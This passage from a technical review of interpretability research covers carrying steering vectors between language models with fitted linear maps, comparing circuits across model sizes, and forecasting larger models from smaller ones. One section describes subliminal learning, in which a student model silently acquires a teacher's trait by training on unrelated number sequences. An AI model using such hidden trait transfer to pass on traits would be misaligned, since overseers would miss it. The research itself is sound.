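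But the maps didn't work across subjects. Maps fitted on 200 TruthfulQA questions had an average R² of −3.83 on GSM8K, and maps fitted on GSM8K averaged −1.73 on TruthfulQA. On new questions of the same kind, they averaged 0.34 and 0.26. A negative R² means the map predicts worse than always guessing the average state. R² was negative across subjects in all 20 pairs, and the researchers concluded that verbal and mathematical reasoning occupy perpendicular subspaces.

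A map can have a negative R² and still carry a steering vector perfectly. Suppose the states for maths problems have a variance of 1, and a map gets every difference between problems right but places all its predictions 2 units too far along one axis. The squared error is 4, so R² is 1 − 4/1 = −3. The steering vector is unaffected because the constant error cancels when we subtract one mean from another. Across the 20 pairs, R² was also nearly uncorrelated with the corrections (−0.07).

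### What the controls rule out

Without random vectors for comparison, Syed's carried vectors would have looked like a clear success. When a vector is meant to stop a model from doing something, general disruption is easy to mistake for the intended effect.

A random vector of the same length can test whether the effect depends on the native vector's direction. In 3,584 dimensions, a random vector's cosine similarity with any given direction is typically about 1/√3,584, or 0.017. Researchers can remove this overlap by making the random vector perpendicular to the native one. If the perpendicular vector also produces the behaviour, the effect doesn't depend on the native direction.

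Neither control tests the map, which can turn many different source vectors into nearly the same target vector. For example, a map that sends (x, y) to (10x, y) turns (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) into (6, 0.8) and (6, −0.8). The source vectors are 106° apart, but the mapped vectors are only 15° apart. If the target's first axis controls refusal, almost any source vector will seem to carry refusal. Random directions drawn in the target model won't reveal this problem, so researchers also need to send random source directions through the map, as Vitenko did.

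### Eleven models and 110 pairs

Armstrong and colleagues used all three controls in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*. They carried vectors between all 110 ordered pairs of 11 chat models, which had 1 to 72 billion parameters and came from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families. They repeated the main experiments with five seeds, drawing new prompts and control directions for each.

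Ridge regression fitted each map to the two models' states at the last token of each prompt, scaled to length 1. The maps differed in their prompts. The general map used 5,400 ordinary questions from nine subject areas. Other maps added "task prompts", which resemble the prompts used to build the vector. For refusal, these were 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions that had not been used to build the vector. The regression had no labels for which instructions were harmful.

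They carried three things:

- **A refusal vector**, built as a difference of means. They added it halfway through the network in most models and counted how many of 64 harmless prompts the model refused.
- **A correctness vector**, built from 50 questions with known answers. It is the state on the correct answer minus the mean state on the wrong ones, averaged over the questions. They used it to choose among the options on ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA, by picking the option whose state projects furthest along the vector.
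- **A sentiment probe**, the difference between the mean states on 50 positive and 50 negative movie reviews.

Recovery, reported for refusal and correctness, is the share of the native vector's effect that the carried vector reproduces. For refusal, the effect is the rise in the share of harmless prompts refused. For correctness, it is the gain in accuracy over ranking the options by the model's ordinary probabilities, so a negative recovery means that the carried vector gave lower accuracy than those probabilities. Only models in which the native vector works can serve as targets, since otherwise there is no effect to recover. This excludes Mistral-7B for refusal and the two smallest models for ARC.

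| Data for the map | Refusal, recovery | ARC, recovery | TruthfulQA, recovery | Sentiment, accuracy (native 89.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions and task prompts | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| Task prompts only | 101% | 87% | 99% | 88.8% |
| Ordinary questions and similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| GSM8K only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
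| Ordinary questions, random source direction | 0% | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |
| No map, random direction in the target | 1% | −150% | −6% | 52.2% |

Transfer ranged from almost none to full, depending on the choice of prompts. For refusal, adding just 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the ordinary questions gave an average recovery of 102%, and recovery was at least 80% in 97% of the 500 runs. The weakest run recovered 44%. Most of the weakest runs had Llama-3.2-1B as the target, where the native vector raises refusals by only about 50 points, so small differences change the recovery percentage a lot.

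The correctness vector needed more data, and the ARC result shows that the prompts must put the model in the kind of state in which the vector operates, not just cover the right subject matter. The ordinary questions included 600 from ARC, but the general map recovered only 16% of the gain, with a confidence interval that includes zero. Those prompts contained only the questions, whereas the correctness vector applies to a question followed by a possible answer.

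Size mattered little for refusal. When the map included task prompts, recovery averaged 102% both within and between families, and its correlation with the size gap was 0.05. The vector from Llama-3.2-1B had 101% of the native effect in Llama-3.1-70B, and transfer in the other direction recovered 96%. Recovery was 97% and 102% in the two smallest targets, which have 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, so Agarwal's threshold doesn't apply to refusal.

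ARC was an exception. The same two models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, were poor sources, with recoveries between −25% and 89% depending on the target, while every larger source recovered at least 86%. Their correctness vectors also barely work on the models they came from. Llama-3.2-1B's vector lowers that model's accuracy from 37% to 34%, and Qwen2.5-1.5B's raises its accuracy only from 45% to 49%. The two models are probably poor sources because they have no good ARC vector to carry, which could also explain some of the decline that Agarwal observed.

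### How much the strength matters

Recovery compares two effects at one steering strength, which can mislead because their ratio can change with strength. Pinto showed this for a related question, whether steering works as well when a model acts as an agent as it does in ordinary chat. In all five cases tested, the ratio was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others. For one vector in Qwen2.5-7B, it ranged from 10 down to 0.8. A vector that only needs a higher strength can therefore look weak or strong depending on which strength the researcher tests.

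Armstrong and colleagues give each target its own strength, the smallest of five at which the native vector makes it refuse half of the harmless prompts. For one seed, they also report refusals at all five strengths, averaged over the targets:

| Vector | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 9% | 27% | 66% | 88% | 74% |
| Carried, with task prompts | 10% | 28% | 67% | 80% | 67% |
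| Carried, ordinary questions only | 7% | 21% | 45% | 62% | 53% |
| Random source direction | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 2% |

Without steering, the models refused 2% of the time. At a strength of 0.4, the map with task prompts recovers (67 − 2)/(66 − 2), or 102%, but at 0.8 it recovers 91%. Over the whole range of strengths, the researchers calculate 95% with task prompts and 67% without. Task prompts still help, but the gap is smaller than the one between the headline figures of 102% and 54%.

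### Coverage

A short derivation shows why the prompts matter so much. It assumes that the target's state y is a linear function of the source's state x, plus noise that averages to zero:

y = xA + b + noise

Here A is the true relation between the models, which the researcher doesn't know. If X again holds the source's centred states on the fitting prompts, we can put this relation into the ridge formula for the map P and average over the noise:

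P = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀX · A = SA

The carried version of a source vector δ is then δSA, while the native vector is δA. The only systematic difference is S, which shrinks δ before the translation. Along a direction in which the source's states have total squared variation s, S keeps a fraction s/(s + λ) of δ's component.

Suppose the source has two axes, the length of a question and the harmfulness of a request. The fitting prompts vary a lot in length but hardly at all in harmfulness, so XᵀX is diagonal with entries 99 and 1. With λ = 1, S multiplies the length component of a vector by 99/100 = 0.99 and the harmfulness component by 1/2 = 0.5. The vector (0.71, 0.71) becomes (0.70, 0.35).

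Armstrong and colleagues define the coverage score as the share of the vector's length that remains:

c = |δS| / |δ| = √((0.99² + 0.5²)/2) = 0.78

If A leaves vectors unchanged, the carried vector points 18° away from the native one. Adding some harmful prompts might raise the second entry from 1 to 9. S then keeps 0.9 of the harmfulness axis, the score rises to 0.95, and the error falls below 3°. If the prompts don't vary in harmfulness, the harmfulness component of the vector disappears. A vector that lies entirely along that axis would be carried as zero, plus noise from the regression. This is roughly what happened to refusal in the map fitted on GSM8K.

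A vector can score low and still point in the right direction. In the first version of the example, a vector that lies entirely along the harmfulness axis scores only 0.5, but its direction is unchanged, and rescaling restores its magnitude. The practical problem in that case is noise, because the regression's random error, relative to the true effect, is about ten times (√99) larger along the harmfulness axis than along the length axis.

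In general, the angle θ between the average carried vector and the native one satisfies

sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²)

where κ is at least 1 and grows when A stretches this particular vector less than others. The researcher can calculate c from the source model's states and λ, without any labels from the target, but κ depends on the unknown A.

Across all maps, pairs and seeds, the score's rank correlation with recovery was 0.67 to 0.71 for refusal and the two correctness tests, and 0.45 for the sentiment probe. For refusal, the relationship was almost a threshold: on average, runs with a score of at least 0.95 recovered 99%, and runs below 0.8 recovered 4%. The average score was 0.46 for the GSM8K map, 0.88 for the general map and 0.97 once the map included 16 prompts of each kind.

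Coverage also explains why maps failed across subjects. In the new set of 11 models, a map fitted on one subject had an average R² of 0.48 on that subject and −1.94 on the others. From TruthfulQA to GSM8K, R² was −3.82, nearly the same as the earlier figure. But a single map fitted on all nine subjects reached 0.47, about as good as nine separate maps. If one matrix can translate verbal and mathematical states equally well, the failures show that regression extrapolates badly, not that each kind of reasoning needs its own translation. Extrapolation also failed when the researchers fitted a map on all but one subject and tested it on the one left out (R² = −0.62).

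Two steering results from other groups fit this account. Chen and colleagues' language vectors worked better for languages that were common in the web text used to fit their map. Vitenko's vector acts at paragraph breaks during reasoning, and many of the roughly 46,700 positions used to fit the maps, drawn from web documents and the models' own reasoning, were at paragraph breaks. It is less clear whether Syed's result fits. Syed's vector separates a fine-tuned model from its original on the same prompts, so the maps could have learned how to carry it only if their data included states from both versions. Nobody has tested whether better coverage would make those vectors specific.

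### What the score doesn't predict

Coverage is a property of the data and predicts very little about which model pairs transfer well. For refusal under the general map, the correlation between coverage and recovery across pairs was −0.05, even though average recovery was 12% with Qwen2.5-7B as the target and 81% with Gemma-2-2B.

Scores aren't comparable between vectors either. Under the general map, the TruthfulQA vector scored 0.64 and recovered 77%, while the refusal vector scored higher, at 0.88, but recovered only 54%. A researcher with a new kind of vector therefore wouldn't know in advance what score is enough.

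Armstrong and colleagues suggest another measure that needs no labels for choosing among source models. They replace the target's state with the translated source state on ordinary prompts and measure how much the target's next-token predictions change. Choosing the source with the smallest change for each target raised refusal recovery under the general map from 54% to 67%. Choosing the best source in hindsight would have given 80%.

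The linear assumption is only approximately right, but the tested alternatives weren't much better. A nonlinear map raised R² by about 0.05, and separate linear maps for small groups of similar prompts were hardly ever more accurate than one map for all of them. A map with an R² of about 0.5 can still carry a vector almost perfectly, because the vector is a difference between averages over 128 prompts of each kind. Errors that vary randomly from prompt to prompt mostly cancel in those averages.

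### Carrying a vector or building a new one

Once the researcher has run the target on harmful and harmless prompts, she could also build a refusal vector there directly. Armstrong and colleagues compared the two options, and added a version built in the target without labels, which is the largest principal component of its states on the same prompts:

| Vector | Prompts | Carried | Built in the target without labels | Built in the target with labels |
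|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 16 of each kind | 103% | 92% | 97% |
| ARC correctness | 200 questions | 88% | −14% | 109% |
| TruthfulQA correctness | 200 questions | 98% | 86% | 101% |

The researchers acknowledge that carrying the refusal vector saves no labelling, because sorting the prompts into harmful and harmless already provides the labels. They still take the transfer as evidence that the two models' refusal mechanisms correspond.

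The 102% result is weaker evidence for that than it sounds. When the fitting data contain both kinds of prompts, the regression can learn to map the source's harmful states to the target's harmful states and its harmless states to the target's harmless ones. The carried vector then ends up close to the target's own difference of means, provided the two kinds of prompts are distinguishable in the source's states. Smith and colleagues' colour network could be stitched into a digit classifier for much the same reason. The result also lacks a matching control, because the researchers sent random source directions only through the general map, not the one fitted with task prompts.

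The 54% of the effect recovered with the general map is more informative about shared structure. That map was fitted on ordinary questions, so it could carry the refusal vector only through relations between the models that hold for other text. Random source directions sent through the same map recovered none of the effect.

Carrying is more useful for correctness and sentiment. The target's unlabelled states on ARC answers aren't enough to identify the direction that separates right from wrong, but a map fitted on those states can carry over a vector that separates them. The carried ARC vector worked about as well as one built from 25 labelled questions in the target. With ten reviews, a carried sentiment probe was nine points more accurate than one built in the target from ten labelled reviews.

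### Parts of a vector that belong to one model

Even with good coverage, a carried vector may lack some of the native vector's effects, because some of these may be peculiar to one model. Research on subliminal learning provides evidence for such effects. In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a teacher model's trait by training on outputs unrelated to that trait. For example, a teacher instructed in its system prompt to love cats writes sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers comes to prefer cats. This works mainly when both models start from the same weights.

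Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that the teacher's system prompt acts largely like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar one. When they removed the vector from the teacher's states while it wrote the numbers, the students acquired almost none of the trait. They conclude that such a vector both makes the model talk about cats, which would mean the same in any model, and shifts the model's choice of numbers in ways that only a copy of the same model can pick up.

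To test this, they built vectors for ten traits, four animals and six emotions, separately in Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B. They then measured whether steering a model with its own vector helped it predict text that either model had written under the influence of the trait:

improvement = (loss without steering − loss with steering) / loss without steering

Steering reliably helped the model predict its own text. OLMo's vectors worsened its predictions of Qwen's number sequences and didn't affect its predictions of Qwen's ordinary text. When both models were versions of OLMo-3-7B, steering helped in every case.

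This supports the idea of model-specific effects, but it doesn't cleanly separate them from shared effects. If the happiness vectors in Qwen and OLMo had the same meaning, OLMo's vector should have helped OLMo predict Qwen's happy text, though not Qwen's numbers. On average over the ten traits, OLMo's vectors helped with neither. The experiment also compares two families at only one size, and Blank and colleagues didn't use a map to carry any vector from one model to the other.

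A transfer map fitted on general text would then lose the source's peculiarities and be unable to add the target's. That could sometimes help, and it might explain why the French vector from Gemma-2-2B worked better in the 9B model than the 9B model's own.

Fitting the regression on task prompts might restore some of the target's own peculiarities, since the regression then uses the target's states on those prompts. In two examples that Armstrong and colleagues print, Llama-3.1-70B refuses harmless requests in almost the same words whether they steer it with its own vector or with one carried from Qwen2.5-7B. Recovery can't measure this kind of similarity because it counts only refusals.

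All these results concern single directions. Armstrong and colleagues used the correctness and sentiment vectors only to read the models' states, not to steer the models. They didn't test SAE features or circuits (a circuit has no single vector to carry), and they say both may need maps of a different form.

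## Do small and large models use the same circuits?

On a few simple tasks, models of different sizes seem to use the same algorithm, built from the same kinds of attention head. The heads are in different places, and larger models tend to use more of them. Researchers compare circuits by looking for them separately in each model.

The answer depends on what counts as the same circuit. In the strictest sense, the same component would do the same job at the same relative depth in both models, such as halfway through each. In a looser sense, both circuits would contain the same kinds of components connected in the same order, regardless of their depth. Or the models might share only an algorithm and implement it with different components, as two programs can sort a list by the same method with different code.

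### Induction heads

An induction head continues a pattern that has already appeared in the text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) identified these heads as a key mechanism of in-context learning, which it measures by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Take the sentence "Anna Petrova opened the letter, and then Anna", and treat each word as one token:

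1. In an early layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the token after it. The state at "Petrova" now includes the information that "Anna" came before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Anna" attends to the token that followed the first "Anna", which is "Petrova".
3. The head copies "Petrova" to the current position and so raises its score as the next word.

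The procedure doesn't depend on what the words mean, so it works on random tokens too.

Models of all sizes form induction heads after roughly 2 to 5 billion training tokens, which makes these heads the best candidate for a circuit that exists at every scale. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial explanation. It proves that training a simplified two-layer transformer stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the parameters, and in its experiments only three of those dimensions accounted for the induction head. This leaves few other solutions that training could reach. But the proof covers a modified architecture and a minimal task, and the training of a language model is far less constrained.

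### The indirect-object circuit

Indirect object identification is the John-and-Mary task from the first section, in which the model should continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small does this and found 26 attention heads of seven kinds. In outline, the circuit works like this:

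1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that the name has appeared before.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) pass this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

The same kind of head can also have opposite effects in different circuits. Copy-suppression heads lower the score of a word that has already appeared and that the model is about to predict. In GPT-2 small, they lower the score of "Mary" and make the model worse at the task. Tigges and colleagues found that in the Pythia models, these heads mainly lower the score of "John" and so make the model better at it.

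### Four tasks across the Pythia models

Tigges and colleagues made the most direct comparison of circuits across sizes. They used Pythia, a family of models with the same training data and setup at every size, and saved copies of each model from throughout its 300 billion tokens of training. Besides the John-and-Mary task, they tested three others:

- **Gendered pronouns:** "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" should lead to "he".
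- **Greater-than:** "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" should lead to a number above 32.
- **Subject–verb agreement:** "The keys on the cabinet" should lead to "are" and not "is".

The researchers used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) to find the circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. EAP-IG scores each connection by estimating from gradients how much the model's performance would change if that connection carried its value from an altered sentence. The researchers then searched for the smallest set of high-scoring connections that could reach 80% of the full model's performance by itself.

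The circuit components appeared at similar points in training at every model size. Name-mover heads, for instance, appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens, during or just before the models learned the John-and-Mary task. Beyond a certain size, larger models didn't learn the tasks any sooner.

The particular heads were much less stable. In Pythia-160M, one head in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Towards the end of training, the main successor head (which, for example, raises the score of "12" after "11"), in layer 5, faded and another in layer 11 took over. The model's performance didn't drop in either case. If a function can move six layers within one model, we shouldn't expect to find it in a matching position in a larger one.

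To check whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads, Tigges and colleagues calculated a ratio for each of the three steps:

share explained = effect of disabling the expected kinds of head / effect of disabling all heads that feed into the step

The ratio was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the output. It stayed fairly level over training and was high in all the models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Pythia-70M never learned the task. Pythia-160M's circuit had no duplicate-token heads, but the larger models' circuits did.

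This is good evidence that the same kinds of head account for most of the computation at each size, but something else could account for up to half of a step. The test for the first step was also lenient. A head qualified if its induction or duplicate-token score was above average, although the researchers then inspected its attention by hand. They followed the algorithm step by step across sizes only on the John-and-Mary task, and they warn that harder tasks, which allow more solutions, may give different results.

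They also report that circuits grow with the model. The correlation between parameter count and the number of components in the circuit was 0.6 for pronouns, 0.72 for agreement and the John-and-Mary task, and 0.9 for greater-than. With six model sizes, only the greater-than correlation would be statistically significant.

Parameter count may not be the right measure of size here anyway. Pythia-410M has 384 attention heads, while Pythia-1B has only 128 wider ones. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, and we can calculate the circuits' sizes from the shares they report:

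| Model | Connections in the whole model | Share in the circuit | Connections in the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1,324 | 32.9% | about 440 |
| Pythia-160M | 11,467 | 12.2% | about 1,400 |
| Pythia-410M | 80,581 | 4.3% | about 3,500 |
| Pythia-1B | 10,009 | 9.4% | about 940 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 80,581 | 2.6% | about 2,100 |

Pythia-1B and Pythia-160M have a similar number of connections, but the circuit in Pythia-1B is smaller. The two sizes aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers deleted connections more readily in Pythia-1B. Still, a circuit's size seems to depend heavily on how many parts the model has.

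### One algorithm, different parts

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, could compare algorithms much more precisely, because they worked out everything their networks did. They trained small networks to combine two elements of a mathematical group, such as two rotations or two reorderings of five objects. Adding hours on a clock is a simple case, where 7 + 8 = 3. The networks convert each number to a rotation, combine the two rotations, and score every possible answer c. For a 12-hour clock, the score would be

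score(c) = 2 cos(2πf(a + b − c)/12)

which reaches its maximum of 2 when c is correct. The frequency f sets how far one hour rotates: 30° if f is 1, and 150° if f is 5. For 7 + 8, the wrong answer 4 scores 1.73 at the first frequency and −1.73 at the second. A network that uses both and adds the scores gives 4 points to the right answer and 0 to this wrong one.

Other mathematical groups need larger matrices instead of rotations, but the procedure is the same. Chughtai and colleagues found it in every network they examined, across seven groups and two architectures. However, when they trained 50 networks on reorderings of five objects, for which six families of matrices are useful, most networks used two families and some used more. The random seed affected which families a network learned and in what order.

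"A Toy Model of Universality" calls this evidence for weak universality, in which models share underlying principles but implement them in partly arbitrary ways. It is also evidence against strong universality, in which all models trained in similar ways would have the same features and circuits. If language models are similar, studying a small model might show which solutions are possible but not which of them a large model uses. However, the networks didn't vary systematically in size, and group operations have an unusually tidy set of equally valid solutions, which natural language may not have.

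Circuits extracted from the same model can also look different. Bayat Makou and colleagues gave each Pythia model five random words, a target word, ten distractors, and then the first five words again. The model had to predict the target, a task that induction heads perform. They extracted the circuits with ACDC, which goes through the connections and deletes each one whose removal barely changes the output. They varied only how common the words were in the training data and repeated each extraction three times with new words, which produced 75 circuits.

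The circuits for rare and common words contained different connections, but so did circuits from repeated extractions at the same word frequency. Connections found only in the rare-word circuits also helped with common words, and vice versa. A core shared by most conditions achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. To check that their tests could find a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers that used separate components for two rules, and the tests detected the separation.

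So differently wired circuits in a small and a large model are weak evidence that the two models perform a task differently. As with SAE dictionaries, it would help to know how much two circuits from the same model differ. Comparing circuits across model sizes is also harder than comparing them across word frequencies. Bayat Makou and colleagues could try one circuit's connections on another circuit's inputs because both circuits came from the same model, but a connection in Pythia-160M has no obvious counterpart in Pythia-1.4B.

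### Components that every task uses

Similar circuits can be misleading as well. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, the John-and-Mary task and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they listed the 10% of components with the highest estimated effect. They defined a task's circuit as the components on at least half of these lists, and reuse as the share of an example's list that is in the task's circuit. For example, if 18 of the 20 components on a list are in the circuit, reuse is 90%.

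They then disabled each task's circuit and measured the loss of accuracy, both on that task and on the others. They did all this for whole components (attention heads and feed-forward blocks) and for single neurons, with EAP-IG and with a second method called relevance patching:

| Measure | Whole components | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, relevance patching | 78.4% | 4.5% |
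| Extra accuracy lost from disabling a task's own circuit instead of another task's, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| The same, relevance patching | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

A task uses nearly the same components on every input, but other tasks use many of those components too. Under EAP-IG, 56% of the components in at least one of two tasks' circuits were in both, on average, compared with about 5% for two random selections of 10% of the components. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were feed-forward blocks.

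If a small and a large model both do addition mainly with feed-forward blocks in their later layers, they don't necessarily share an addition circuit. The large model might also rely mainly on those blocks to answer science questions. Comparing unrelated tasks across the two models would be a good control for any study of circuits across sizes. Tigges and colleagues' result is less exposed to this problem because they identified name movers by what these heads do in the task, not just by their importance.

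Neurons are specific to a task, but the neurons that matter change so much from one input to the next that there is hardly a stable circuit to compare. Few neurons have a close match in another network anyway. The figure may somewhat understate reuse, since 10% of the neurons is more than 22,000, and the order of the less important ones could be mostly noise. The few that recurred were important, since disabling them reduced the models' accuracy by about half of its original level, beyond the drop from disabling random neurons. Li and Subramani also tested SAE features in Gemma-2-2B and found them about as task-specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

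The circuits found also depend heavily on the method. EAP-IG and relevance patching found component circuits for the same task that overlapped by only 0.23, less than the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks. On the copying task, Bayat Makou and colleagues compared circuits of matched size in models above 160 million parameters and found that EAP-IG's circuits recovered 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC's recovered 79% to 99%. Tigges and colleagues avoided such weak circuits by requiring each circuit to recover 80% of the model's performance.

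### Does the design of attention matter more than size?

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that it does. In standard attention, each head computes its own keys, which help determine where it attends, and its own values, which determine what it copies. Many newer models use grouped-query attention instead, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. Pythia has the standard design and Qwen2.5 the grouped one. Venkatesh disabled heads in order of importance and counted how many it took to do 80% of the possible damage to a task:

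| Model | John and Mary | Induction | Recalling facts that all sizes know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The two families' counts measure different things. Disabling one shared set of keys and values in Qwen disables every head that uses it, six or seven at a time, as Venkatesh notes in an appendix. Six steps in Qwen2.5-7B could therefore disable up to 42 heads, compared with 28 in Pythia-6.9B, and one step on the John-and-Mary task disables seven, compared with three. Qwen still has a clear advantage only in the last column. When Venkatesh tested Pythia-6.9B on all the facts it knew, including harder ones, four heads were enough there too.

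These circuits may also not be specific to particular tasks. In both of the larger Qwen models, the same group of heads in the first layer matters most for the John-and-Mary task and for recalling facts. Those heads may do basic processing that the model needs for almost any text. As a control, Venkatesh disabled random heads in the middle of the network, which did no damage, but that can't rule out this possibility. Testing whether the first-layer heads also matter for unrelated tasks would be more informative.

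Venkatesh acknowledges that the families also differ in training data and tokenizer, and that isolating the effect of attention would require training matched models with each design. Some results are also hard to reconcile. Venkatesh gives both one and eight as the number of steps for fact recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B, which makes it difficult to assess the claim that these circuits change abruptly between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Venkatesh also finds no working induction circuit in Pythia-160M, yet that model copied the target with at least 92.9% accuracy in Bayat Makou and colleagues' test, which repeated five words instead of one.

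The comparisons within each family are more useful for our question. On the John-and-Mary task, the number of heads doesn't rise steadily with size in either family. The most important head is between half and two thirds of the way through all three Pythia models. In Qwen2.5, it is in the last layer of the smallest model and the first layer of the other two. Pairing layers by relative depth would therefore have failed to match the smallest model's head with those in the larger models.

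Other work finds partial similarity between model families. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits for modular arithmetic share 52% to 82% of their structure across GPT-2, Pythia and Llama. This range is hard to interpret without knowing how much structure two extractions from the same model would share. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) finds that mechanisms differ between architectures at around a billion parameters. It suggests looking for regularities within a class of models, and notes that a circuit from one frontier model may not transfer to another if these differences persist at larger sizes.

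### Tasks that only larger models can do

When a small and a large model can both do a task, the small model's circuit is a reasonable first guess at the large model's algorithm and the kinds of attention heads involved. Researchers can then test that guess in the large model. If the small model can't do the task, it may have no circuit to start from.

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, picks the letter of the right answer to MMLU questions. Chinchilla scored 68%, while the versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters scored 25% and 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers could therefore test whether methods from small models work in a large one, but not whether small and large models use the same circuits for this task.

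The methods worked well for finding the relevant components. Lieberum and colleagues calculated how much each component directly raised the score of the correct letter. Of Chinchilla's 5,200 attention heads and feed-forward blocks, 45 accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. When the researchers replaced the activations of these 45 with those from a question with a different answer, the model mostly switched to that answer. The 45 included "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the correct letter and copy it.

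The heads attended to the answer letters themselves. The model therefore didn't use the mechanism that induction heads would suggest, which is to copy each letter to the text of the answer it labels, then attend to the text of the right answer to retrieve the letter.

Explaining what the heads represent was harder. Three dimensions were enough to describe how each correct-letter head chose between A, B, C and D, and they seemed to represent a letter's position in the list. But when the researchers replaced A to D with random capital letters, the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance. The heads apparently also relied on something specific to A to D.

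Smaller models, such as the Qwen2.5-7B that Gorbett and Jana tested, can now answer such questions, so researchers could look for correct-letter heads in a 7B model and compare them with Chinchilla's.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied how planning develops across Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They built attribution graphs, which are circuits made of features instead of heads. The features come from transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict a feed-forward block's output from its input. One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", which requires the model to represent "accountant" before it writes the article.

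The 14B model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, while the 0.6B and 1.7B models always wrote "a". In the 14B model, features for "accountant" activated other features that favour "an". The 4B and 8B models had similar features but often failed to activate enough of them. Where a model had failed, Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the strength of these features by five, which made it much more likely to write "an". Multiplying random features didn't help. A circuit from the 4B model would therefore have been a good guide to the 14B model, even though the 4B model was often wrong, but one from the 0.6B model would have shown little except a preference for "a".

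*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) also compares attribution graphs across Qwen-3 sizes, on 23 questions where models failed. The contribution of the text's first token, which attention heads often use as a default target, generally shrank from 0.6B to 8B. In one maths problem it fell from 0.145 to 0.041. This suggests that the larger models generally rely less on that token, but it doesn't show whether they use a different algorithm.

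Even the 14B model can be a poor guide to a stronger one. Earlier work found that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme before it starts the second line of a couplet, then writes a line that leads up to it. Hanna and Ameisen looked for this planning in Qwen-3. In the larger models, features for the rhyming sound were active at the end of the first line, and changing them changed the rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words leading up to the new rhyme didn't suit it any better than the original words, so there was little sign that the models had planned the line around it.

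Hanna and Ameisen note that circuits for multi-step reasoning questions also look similar across a much larger gap in model size, between Gemma-2-2B and Claude. They don't measure how similar the circuits are, but the resemblance counts somewhat against Usama and Chang's expectation that discoveries about reasoning won't generalise.

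## Can a small model predict what a larger one contains before anyone looks inside?

Small models can predict what a larger model contains to a limited extent. They predict fairly well which concepts will be easy to steer in the larger model and, if both models are from the same family, roughly how deep in the network to steer. They don't reliably predict how strong the effect will be, and they can't reveal features that only the larger model has.

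### What counts as a forecast

A forecast is a statement that a researcher derives from small models alone and then checks in the larger one. She may use the larger model's published width, depth and training data, but not its activations. This excludes vectors carried over by a fitted map, however well they work, because fitting the map uses those activations. She might forecast that a single direction separates polite texts from rude ones, that steering works best 40% of the way through the network, or that a vector of a given relative length will raise refusals by 30 points.

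The forecast also has to beat a guess that needs no small model. One way to score this is

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast / error of the guess)

A perfect forecast scores 1, and one that is no better than the guess scores 0. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, provide the numbers for an example. They tried every layer and settled on layer 13 of 32 in Llama-2-7B and layer 21 of 40 in Qwen-1.5-14B. Scaling the first result by depth gives a forecast of layer 16 for the second model, which is five layers too early. Guessing the middle, layer 20, misses by only one. The skill is 1 − 5/1 = −4, so the researcher would have done better to ignore the smaller model. (This is a hard test, because the two models come from different families.)

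A researcher with several small models can also extrapolate a trend from them to the larger one. The baseline for judging that extrapolation is the assumption that nothing changes beyond the largest model she has tested.

### Why networks of different widths might agree

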